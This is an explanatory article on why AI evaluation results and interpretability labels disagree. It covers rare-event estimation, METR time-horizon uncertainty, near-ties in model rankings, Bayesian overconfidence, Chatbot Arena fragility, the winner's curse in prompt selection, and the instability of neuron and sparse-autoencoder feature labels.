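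Other methods try to calculate a rare failure's probability directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) compares four of them on a benchmark developed by Wu and Hilton. The task is to estimate how often a small language model, given random input, has one particular token as its top choice for the next token. The true probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

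Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for having searched. For the rarest tokens, they often found no such input, so their estimates were zero. An evaluator who relied on them might conclude that a rare failure was impossible.

The third method, QLD, works with the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. It splits each recorded activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. A thousand activations yield a million combinations. QLD's estimates never collapsed to zero, but the method treats the two parts as independent when they may not be. The estimates tended to be too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

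Parulekar and Liu's own method also uses activations, but it breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large group of simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Multiplying together the shares kept in each round gives the estimated probability. If the method keeps half each round, an event with a chance of one in a billion takes about 30 rounds. These estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's, but their errors varied more from token to token.

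The best method depended on the relative weight given to overestimates and underestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new method beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Two evaluators could therefore agree on all the results but choose different methods, and their estimates for the rarest failures would differ systematically.

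Even the "true" values were uncertain. They came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, but a token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times among them, which gives a standard error of about 48% of the value. The models were also tiny, with one to four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens, so it isn't known how well any of these methods works on a large model answering real prompts.

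### Time horizons and the longest tasks

A few tasks can also decide how capable a model appears. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of a task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, but the horizon is in hours and has no upper limit. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence about where its success rate drops to 50%, so a wide range of values for h will fit the data.

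This happened in early 2026. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then received a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

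The interval for Opus 4.6 was more than three times as wide in hours as the interval for Opus 4.5, but the ratio of its upper end to its lower end was only slightly larger, at about 12 compared with 11. Whether the uncertainty grew therefore depends on the scale, as it does for the largest of n values.

METR had about 230 tasks, but very few were long and none took over 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion times and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that such estimates are more common for long tasks.

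A March analysis by METR (2026) shows how much a few tasks can matter. It recalculated the time horizons without the 34 tasks that were publicly available. For most models the result changed by 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate.

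An evaluator could reasonably have used only private tasks. That evaluator would have disagreed with METR about Opus 4.6 but hardly at all about most other models. Running each task more often would not have resolved the disagreement, because the two evaluators would still have used different tasks.

Unexpected failures on the easiest tasks can also change a model's horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The curve of success rate against task length has to be shallow to fit failures on trivial tasks. Without those failures, it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

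The times people take to complete the tasks are another source of uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which would make the best models' horizons too long. By one rough calculation, correcting for this would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that a different correction, for people's failed attempts, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

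The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor has no effect on the doubling time. How much progress a doubling represents is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI systems. An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

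In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new assessment includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks supply the missing evidence, because an evaluator can't put an upper limit on a model's horizon without tasks the model fails.

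## The view that near-ties keep the winner from settling

Evaluators often report a choice instead of a number. They might name the best model, the most effective prompt, or the better of two explanations for a model's behavior. On this view, their choices can keep conflicting no matter how much data they collect, because the leading candidates are nearly equal.

When two models are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can change the winner. Suppose model A scores 70.00% on 10,000 questions and model B scores 69.99%. If B gets two more answers right, its score rises by only 0.02 points, but it overtakes A. In mathematical terms, the argmax, meaning the item with the highest score, is discontinuous because an arbitrarily small change in the scores can replace it. The same applies when a researcher picks out the text that activates a neuron most strongly.

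When K models are exactly equally good, two evaluators who draw their own questions name different winners with probability (K − 1)/K at any sample size. They disagree half the time with two models and 90% of the time with ten.

Real models are rarely exactly equal, so evaluators with enough data will usually agree on the winner. But the amount of data needed rises with the inverse square of the gap between the models. For two models at around 70% accuracy that are one point apart, each evaluator needs about 16,000 questions to bring the chance of conflicting verdicts down to 5%. If the models are a tenth of a point apart, each evaluator needs about 1.6 million.

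These conflicts matter little to someone who just wants a good model. The average loss is the true margin multiplied by the chance of choosing the wrong model. Whatever the margin, this loss is at most 0.17 times the standard error of the difference, or 1.1 points with 100 questions and 0.11 points with 10,000. The conflicts matter more when being named the winner has consequences of its own, as in a public ranking.

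Near-ties can't explain the growing gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between their graders, because those graders reported success rates for a single model and did not choose a winner.

### Opposite verdicts from a fair coin

When two models are equally good, evaluations can keep disagreeing about which is better as data grow, but the disagreement doesn't increase. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) describes a different kind of tie, in which more data makes two careful laboratories more certain of opposite conclusions.

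Each laboratory tosses a fair coin many times, but considers only two explanations of the results. One is that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and the other is that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both explanations are wrong, and equally so. The laboratories start by giving each a probability of one half, then update by Bayes' rule. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% explanation by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. If there are d more heads than tails, the odds are therefore

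1.5^d.

A surplus of 12 heads gives odds of about 130 to 1, a probability above 99%, whether the laboratory has made 20 tosses or a million. But the typical surplus of heads or tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 32 after 1,000 tosses to 1,000 after a million. Nearly every large sample therefore gives overwhelming support to one of the wrong explanations, and which one is a matter of luck.

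The table shows how often a laboratory reaches a moderate verdict, giving both explanations a probability between 1% and 99%. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often two laboratories reach opposite verdicts, each more than 99% certain. The last column repeats this for a case where one explanation is slightly better, 42% against 60%.

| Tosses per laboratory | Moderate verdict (40% or 60%) | Opposite verdicts (40% or 60%) | Opposite verdicts (42% or 60%) |
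|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 42% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 47% | almost 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 49% | almost 0% |

After a million tosses, both laboratories would find that the coin landed heads very close to 50.0% of the time, yet there would be a 49% chance that they were almost certain of opposite explanations. The same would happen to two evaluators who asked whether an AI model's success rate was 40% or 60% when it was really 50%. These evaluators have the same starting beliefs and method but different samples, unlike Ana and Ben, who read the same test results differently.

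The disagreement grows only if the two explanations make different predictions. Yang and Zhu contrast this with the case of accurate scales that two laboratories suspect of reading too high or too low by an unknown amount. As the data accumulate, both explanations predict an error close to zero, so more data doesn't push the verdict to an extreme. If the laboratories know how much individual readings vary, the probability that each assigns to "too high" behaves like a random number between 0 and 1, however many readings it takes. The two laboratories would then be more than 99% sure of opposite verdicts only 0.02% of the time.

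Asking which of two equally good models is better resembles the problem of the scales. Two evaluators who state their uncertainty properly will often favor different models, but they will seldom both be confident. If they underestimate the variation in their data, they will reach extreme verdicts more often.

### When one explanation is slightly better

In the last column of the table, the disagreement rises and then falls. The 42% explanation is closer to the truth, so the evidence favors it slightly on average, and this advantage grows in proportion to the number of tosses. The effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Early on, luck can outweigh the advantage and be large enough to produce near-certainty, but with enough tosses the advantage becomes larger than the effect of luck.

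Yang and Zhu found that with 1,000 tosses, a laboratory would be more than 99% certain of the worse explanation 14.8% of the time. The chance of this overconfident mistake exceeds 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611, then falls toward zero.

The overconfidence lasts longer when the explanations are closer to a tie. Replacing 42% with 41% roughly halves the better explanation's advantage, and the overconfidence lasts until about 49,000 tosses. It also requires the explanations to be wrong in opposite directions. If the choice is between 40% and 42%, a surplus of heads supports the better explanation, and strong support for the worse one doesn't arise in the same way.

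Evolutionary biologists noticed the problem when using Bayesian methods to work out from DNA which species share a recent ancestor. The methods often gave family trees probabilities close to 100%, even when different analyses supported incompatible trees. All such analyses use simplified models of how DNA changes, so the model behind every candidate tree is somewhat wrong.

Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species using a true tree that was only slightly better supported than its two rivals, then analyzed it with a simplified model. A wrong tree received more than 99% support in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 DNA positions and in 16.6% of datasets with 10,000. Sequencing ten times as much DNA would therefore have made a biologist more likely to end up confidently wrong, although the true tree would win with enough data.

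One remedy is to check whether either explanation fits the data. After a million tosses, the observed result would be about 200 standard errors from the result expected from a 60% coin, so a simple test would reject both explanations. If someone thought to include a fair coin as a third explanation, that would also solve the problem.

The statisticians Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller proposed a remedy that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Their method, BayesBag, creates many new datasets by sampling at random from the original, with repetition allowed. It calculates the probability of each explanation given each new dataset, then averages those probabilities across the datasets to get what statisticians call a bagged posterior.

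Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 more heads than tails in a million tosses. The ordinary method gives the 60% explanation a probability of nearly 1. In the resampled datasets, the surplus varies by about 1,000 in either direction, so heads are ahead in about 84% of them, and the averaged probability is about 84%. This is far more sensible, because chance could easily have produced the surplus. Across many laboratories, the averaged probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that two laboratories reach opposite verdicts, each with more than 99% confidence, falls from 49% to 0.02%. They would still lean in opposite directions half the time. The drawback of averaging is that confidence grows more slowly when one of the explanations is correct.

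### How two votes changed the leader

The lead on Chatbot Arena was once so small that removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues found this in an older set of votes, in which two versions of GPT-4 held the top places.

The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used for sports. Each model i has a strength θᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

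1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The ranking uses the strengths that best fit all the votes. Testing every pair of votes to find the most damaging one would have meant recalculating the ranking about 1.65 billion times. Instead, the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most and recalculated the ranking once to check the result. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the ranking.

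Both decisive votes were surprising defeats for second-place GPT-4-1106-preview, one by the model ranked 43rd and one by the model ranked 45th. Losing to a much weaker opponent lowers a model's estimated strength more than losing to a close rival, and removing these two votes was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview first.

| Data | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
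| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (AI search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, was much more robust than those from the crowdsourced sites. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and judges may explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a bigger gap between the top two would also have made its ranking more robust. This comparison can't show how much each of these mattered.

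A ranking can be fragile without careless voters, simply because the best competitors are close. In basketball, the winner of most games is undisputed, yet 17 of nearly 110,000 games decided which team came first.

### Is removing the worst votes a fair test?

One objection is that random deletions would rarely remove the most damaging votes. If someone deleted two Chatbot Arena votes at random, the odds against removing this particular pair would be about 1.65 billion to one. The researchers addressed this by deleting a random 1% of the comparisons in each dataset, 100 times over. The leader never changed in any dataset except Chatbot Arena's human votes, where it stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials.

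The two-vote result is a worst case, but the random deletions are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. Deleting a random fraction f of the data typically moves an estimate by √(f/(1 − f)) times its standard error, which is only about a tenth of a standard error when f is 1%.

If such small disturbances changed Chatbot Arena's leader 23% of the time, the leader was ahead by only about 0.07 standard errors. A fresh set of 57,477 votes would then put the other model first almost half the time by chance alone. Fresh data could also change the winner in the datasets that passed all 100 trials, since a dataset with a lead of only 0.3 standard errors would probably have passed too.

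Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings that treat models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, which is a better way to report such a small lead. But removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed which models shared first place. The overlap rule also has a sharp cutoff, so a small change in an interval's endpoint can move a model into or out of the group.

When cleaning data, one evaluator might discard votes that look like spam or mistakes while another keeps them. If a handful of votes determines the winner, reasonable decisions about which votes to count could also determine it.

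### Why more data doesn't make a small lead sturdier

A larger sample makes a real lead more statistically significant, but it doesn't raise the share of the data that someone would have to remove to erase the lead. Suppose two models answer the same questions. Model A alone is right on 10.5% of them, model B alone is right on 10%, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong, so A leads by half a percentage point.

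| Questions | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | Questions to remove to erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.35 | 5 (0.5%) |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | 3.5 | 500 (0.5%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.045 points | 11 | 5,000 (0.5%) |

With a million questions, chance no longer plausibly explains A's lead. But the lead still depends on half a percent of the questions, as it did with a thousand.

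Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, showed that this holds for a wide range of statistical methods. They approximated the largest change that removing a fraction α of the data can cause as

σ × T(α).

Here σ measures the noise in the data, and T(α) depends on how strongly the most influential observations affect the result. As the number of observations N grows, both normally settle at fixed values above zero, so σ × T(α) does too. The ordinary standard error is σ/√N, so it keeps shrinking.

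If Δ is the change needed to reverse a conclusion, removing a fraction α can reverse it when

Δ/σ ≤ T(α).

For influences that follow a bell curve, T(1%) is about 0.027. A result is statistically significant at the usual level if Δ/σ is above 1.96/√N, which is 0.062 for 1,000 observations and 0.002 for a million. With a million observations, a result with Δ/σ between 0.002 and 0.027 is significant, but removing the right 1% of the data would reverse it. Below about 5,400 observations there is no such range, because any result large enough to be significant is also large enough to survive the removal.

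This fragility comes from asking about an effect that is small compared with the noise, and it can occur without outliers or a faulty statistical model. Broderick and colleagues found it in simulated data that matched their model exactly. They also found it in published economics studies, though some results survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. In a study of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico, the estimated effect on business profits was negative but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Removing one household made the estimate positive, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain.

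When one candidate is really ahead, the share of the data needed to erase its lead stays constant as the data grow. In an exact tie, the lead comes from luck and shrinks as a share of the data, so erasing it takes a smaller share too. With two equal models that differ on 20% of questions, the typical lead is about 14 questions out of 1,000, or 1.4%, but about 450 out of a million, or 0.045%. A tiny percentage from a very large dataset is therefore partly a result of the dataset's size. If the leading Chatbot Arena models were truly about equal, comparing MT-bench's 2.7% with Chatbot Arena's 0.003% exaggerates the difference in quality between the two evaluations.

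### The winner's curse

A close contest can also distort the winner's score. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts and reports the highest score. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, so the reported score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Unlike an ordinary systematic error, it comes from choosing among scores that are each right on average.

If K candidates are equally good and each score has a bell-curve error with standard error s, the best score overstates its true value by an average of at most

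s√(2 ln K).

The proof is short. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) can't exceed the sum of e^(t × error) over all K candidates. The average of that sum is K e^(t²s²/2). Because the exponential function curves upward, e^(t × average largest error) is no greater than the average of e^(t × largest error). Taking logarithms gives

average largest error ≤ (ln K)/t + ts²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/s, which gives the formula. The candidates' errors don't have to be independent.

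When the errors are independent, the actual overstatement is somewhat below this limit. The table shows it in percentage points for candidates that all have a true accuracy of 60%.

| Candidates | 500 questions | 5,000 questions | 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

More evaluation data reduces the overstatement, following the square-root law, if the evaluator adds questions, but increases it if the evaluator adds candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the overstatement, so the evaluator needs more than four times as many questions to cancel the increase.

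Two evaluators who search equally hard will overstate their results by about the same amount, so the winner's curse adds little to the gap between them. It adds more when one searches harder than the other. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two equally good AI systems on 500 questions. They made all the prompts equally good, gave one system three to choose from, and varied the number available to the other.

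The best score was 1.5 points too high on average with three prompts and 4.0 points too high with 50. Independent errors would have produced 1.9 and 4.9 points, but all the prompts were tested on the same questions, so their errors were partly shared. The system with 50 prompts beat the one with three in 94% of trials, although neither was better. When the two systems were tested on separate sets of questions, the one with more prompts still won 71% to 88% of the time, depending on how many prompts each had.

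Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes the overstatement, as long as the developer reports the new score whatever it is. But it does not show that the winner was the best candidate, and another developer who ran the same search might have chosen a different one.

### Choosing softly

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN to evaluate the whole process of searching for prompts and choosing among them. It starts after a developer has finished searching and has a shortlist. SIREN randomly splits a separate set of questions into two halves. It uses scores on one half to weight the prompts and scores on the other to calculate the result. It repeats this ten times and averages the results.

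Instead of giving all the weight to the winner, SIREN gives a prompt with score s a weight proportional to

e^(s/τ).

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor the best prompts. When τ is very small, the winner gets nearly all the weight, and when τ is large, the weights are almost equal. A small change in the scores then causes only a small change in the weights, which removes the discontinuity.

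This makes the error bars more reliable near ties. In a simulation with two prompts and 500 questions, Zhang and colleagues compared the soft method with hard selection, which gives all the weight to the winner of each split. The soft method's 95% intervals contained the value it was estimating between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. With hard selection, the rate fell as low as 89.8%, which means the intervals missed about twice as often as they should have in the worst case.

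Hard selection's intervals were wrong most often when one prompt was truly about 4 to 5 points better. That gap was small enough for the wrong prompt to win some of the splits and large enough for the mistake to matter. The usual calculation treated the winner as fixed, so it missed the variation from switching between prompts and underestimated the total spread by up to 15%. At an exact tie, the intervals were right 93.6% of the time, because it makes no difference which of two equally good prompts wins. With more questions, the problem should be worst at smaller gaps, such as about half a point with 50,000 questions.

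The drawback of soft selection is that it includes prompts no sensible developer would use. Suppose one prompt has 40% accuracy and another has 30%. SIREN set τ to 1 in its main experiments, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. These settings would give the prompts weights of about 52% and 48%. The combined accuracy, which is the expected score if the developer picks a prompt at random according to the weights, would be about 35%. Setting τ to 0.1 raises it to 37%, while a developer who always used the better prompt would get 40%.

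This makes the study's results on real models easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two prompt-search methods and four search budgets, for 176 combinations. They compared each reported score with a reference value for soft selection. Across the four pairings of subject and search method, the winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference, while SIREN's was within 0.2 points of it.

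In these experiments, most of that difference arose because the winners were better than the rest of the shortlist, and the winner's curse added very little. The researchers used fresh data to check how closely each method estimated the performance of its own selection rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the winning prompt's score and 0.24 points for SIREN. Both methods were right about whether the tuned system beat the default in 165 of the 176 combinations.

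For example, the best prompt for Qwen2.5-7B at the smallest search budget scored 32.4% on mathematics questions. Choosing the best prompt on half the questions and testing it on the other half gave an average of 32.3% over ten repetitions. SIREN reported 21.3% because its average included much weaker prompts.

The choice between the two rules can also change whether a prompt search appears to have helped. With another search method, the best mathematics prompt for the model Yi-1.5 scored 21.4%, and repeated testing on held-out questions gave 21.1%. The default prompt scored 19.6%, so an evaluator who planned to use the best prompt would conclude that the search had helped. An evaluator who used SIREN's estimate of 19.3% would infer that the search had done slight harm. If these figures are close to the truth, more questions would make both evaluators more confident in their opposing conclusions,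 because they are measuring different things.

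## The view that the strongest example keeps being replaced

Researchers often describe part of a language model by the texts that activate it most strongly. On this view, their descriptions can keep changing as they add texts, because new texts keep replacing the old ones as the strongest examples.

To name a neuron, a researcher reads the ten or so texts in a large collection that activate it most. If eight of them are about football, the researcher calls the neuron a football neuron. Language models now do much of this work. One model reads the top texts and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the neuron. The description gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

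### How often the top text changes

Suppose a researcher has n texts and adds n more from the same source. If the texts are independent and no two activations are exactly equal, each of the 2n texts is equally likely to be the strongest. Half of them are new, so the top text changes with probability one half. The same holds for every other place in the top ten, so on average five of the ten are new, whether the researcher doubles a thousand texts or a billion.

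If the collection grows from n texts to m, the old top text stays at the top with probability n/m. For growth from 1,000 texts to a million, that probability is 0.1%, and there is a 99% chance that the whole top ten is new.

The changes do become rarer per text. When the researcher adds texts one at a time, the k-th text takes first place with probability 1/k, so the expected number of changes between n texts and m is

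1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/m ≈ ln(m/n).

That comes to about 0.69 changes per doubling, or 6.9 between 1,000 texts and a million.

How often the top text changes depends only on the order of the activations. The tail of their distribution therefore doesn't affect it, though it does affect the size of the maximum. The neurons in the last layer of BERT mostly produce values between −1 and 1. Once their strongest responses are near the limit, they can't rise much further, but new texts can still displace the old ones by tiny margins.

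Two evaluators with separate collections never have the same top text. If each takes a random half of one large corpus, they have the same top text one time in three. (Any given text has a 1/4 chance of being in both halves and a 3/4 chance of being in at least one, so the strongest text that either evaluator drew has a 1/3 chance of being in both.) In both cases, the disagreement persists as the collections grow, but it doesn't increase. It also can't explain the widening gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between their graders, because those graders counted successful requests and never had to describe the strongest answer.

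### When the meaning settles

A new top text doesn't necessarily change a neuron's description. If every text that strongly activates a neuron is a question about song lyrics, each new top text will be another such question, and the description will stay the same.

Names are less reliable when the tail contains several kinds of text. If two kinds are equally common and have the same distribution of activations, each new top text is equally likely to be either kind. Two evaluators who each read only their top text will name different kinds half the time, however large their samples are. Reading the top ten nearly always solves this, because all ten will be the same kind only about 0.2% of the time.

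The name can also change as the collection grows. Suppose 99.9% of texts are of a common kind whose activations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 0.1% are of a rare kind whose bell curve has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the expected strongest activation of each kind, how often the top text is of the common kind, and how often two evaluators with separate collections have top texts of different kinds.

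| Texts per evaluator | Strongest common text | Strongest rare text | Top text is common | Evaluators' top texts differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 95% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 76% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 25% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 0.5% | 1% |

With 1,000 texts, an evaluator has about one rare text, and it is seldom stronger than the best of the 999 common ones. With a million, there are about 1,000 rare texts, and one of them is almost always the strongest because their spread is wider. Two evaluators would probably both name the neuron after the common kind at 1,000 texts and after the rare kind at a million. At around 30,000 texts, they would contradict each other about half the time.

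The disagreement therefore rises and then falls, but it may rise again. Suppose one text in ten million belongs to a third kind, with a standard deviation of 4. Two evaluators with a million texts each would rarely notice it. With a billion texts each, the strongest example of the third kind would be about level with the strongest of the second, at roughly 10, and the evaluators' names for the neuron would start to conflict again. How many times this can happen depends on how many rare kinds of text a neuron responds to strongly, which nobody knows for real models.

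### Different names from different corpora

The classic evidence that a neuron's label can change comes from BERT, a model Google released in 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages chosen for question answering, other Wikipedia text, and novels. Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

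To see how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had strongly activated a neuron, had strongly activated a random direction, or had been picked at random. A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons in a layer, so there is no particular reason for it to stand for a concept.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
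|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The paper says the annotators studied 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate corpora also add up to 25. This suggests that 25 is the number of sentence sets, in which case the average comes from far fewer neurons.

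Random directions did as well as neurons. A random direction produced a clear pattern in its top ten sentences 82% of the time, so such a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

One of the researchers' three explanations is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's internal representation of it, so the strongest sentences in different corpora come from different regions of the model's internal space.

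Another possible explanation is that BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore often neighbors, and they look alike even if the direction means nothing. This would explain the patterns for random directions.

The last is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

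Unusual sentences also contribute. On the Quora data, the most atypical 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the changes of meaning remained after the researchers removed the most atypical 10% of sentences.

The experiment varied the corpus, so it shows what could happen when someone adds a new source. The ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between pairs of corpora. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus produced a higher activation than every top sentence from the other. Pooling those two corpora would give a top ten from the stronger one alone, so a researcher who had started with the weaker one would lose all ten examples. The experiment didn't vary the amount of text from one corpus, so it doesn't show that names change as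 a sample grows.

### The missing experiment on sample size

A direct test would keep the source of the texts the same, increase only their number, and record whether each neuron's name changed. No published experiment appears to have done this for a language model.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* has the nearest equivalent, an image experiment that gives two neurons as examples. One neuron was labelled "merchandising" with 100 pictures, "slogan" with 1,000, and "signage" with both 10,000 and 50,000. With the same numbers of pictures, the other was labelled "sculpture", then "reptiles", then "python" both times. Two neurons are too few to show how often labels change or when they stop changing.

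The method starts with a fixed list of concepts and picks the one that best matches the neuron's responses over the whole collection, not just the top ten. Each match score is a kind of average, so the chosen label settles as the collection grows, unless two concepts are nearly tied.

Rare concepts take longer. One of the paper's measures, called AUROC, is the chance that a neuron responds more strongly to a random picture showing the concept than to a random picture without it. If a share ρ of n pictures shows the concept, the paper proves that with 95% confidence the error is at most

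√(ln 40 / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)).

With 50,000 pictures, this limit is 0.01 for a concept that appears in half of them and 0.19 for a concept that appears in one in 1,000. AUROC runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.19 could easily change which label scores highest.

The paper also measured how much the labels depended on the particular pictures by resampling the collection 100 times with replacement. For a standard image model, two naming methods gave their most frequent label in 67% and 79% of the resamples on average. For another model, the second method did so in only 28%. So even names based on a whole collection can be unstable, though this kind of instability should decline as the collection grows.

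### Features from sparse autoencoders

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so any single name for it is misleading. Many researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE is a small separate network that studies a language model's internal state. At each layer, the model represents its input as a list of numbers, h. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this list has 768 numbers. The SAE turns it into a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses z to rebuild the original:

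z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature. The function σ sets weak entries to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (a penalty for using many features),

where α sets the size of the penalty. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input. Each feature also has a direction, which is the pattern of numbers it contributes to the reconstruction. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, and they usually name it from its top texts, as they would a neuron.

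Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested what happens when researchers draw new examples from the same corpus. Using SAEs for two language models, they scored roughly 250 features at a time on four measures of how well a description predicts a feature's activity. For each measure, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 would mean that features that scored well on one draw also scored well on the next. The values for new draws were poor, ranging from −0.08 to 0.35. On three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring features from two different draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict.

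The descriptions remained similar in wording even when the scores changed greatly. This would be expected if new examples replaced the old ones without changing a feature's meaning. But it is weak evidence, because any two short descriptions in the same style can score high on automatic similarity measures. The draws were also all the same size, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as the sample grows.

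### More training data for the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from text, so "more data" can also mean more text for training it. Researchers have varied only the amount of this text.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 data, varying only the random initial weights. They then searched for each of one SAE's 16,384 features in the other 95. Two features matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable.

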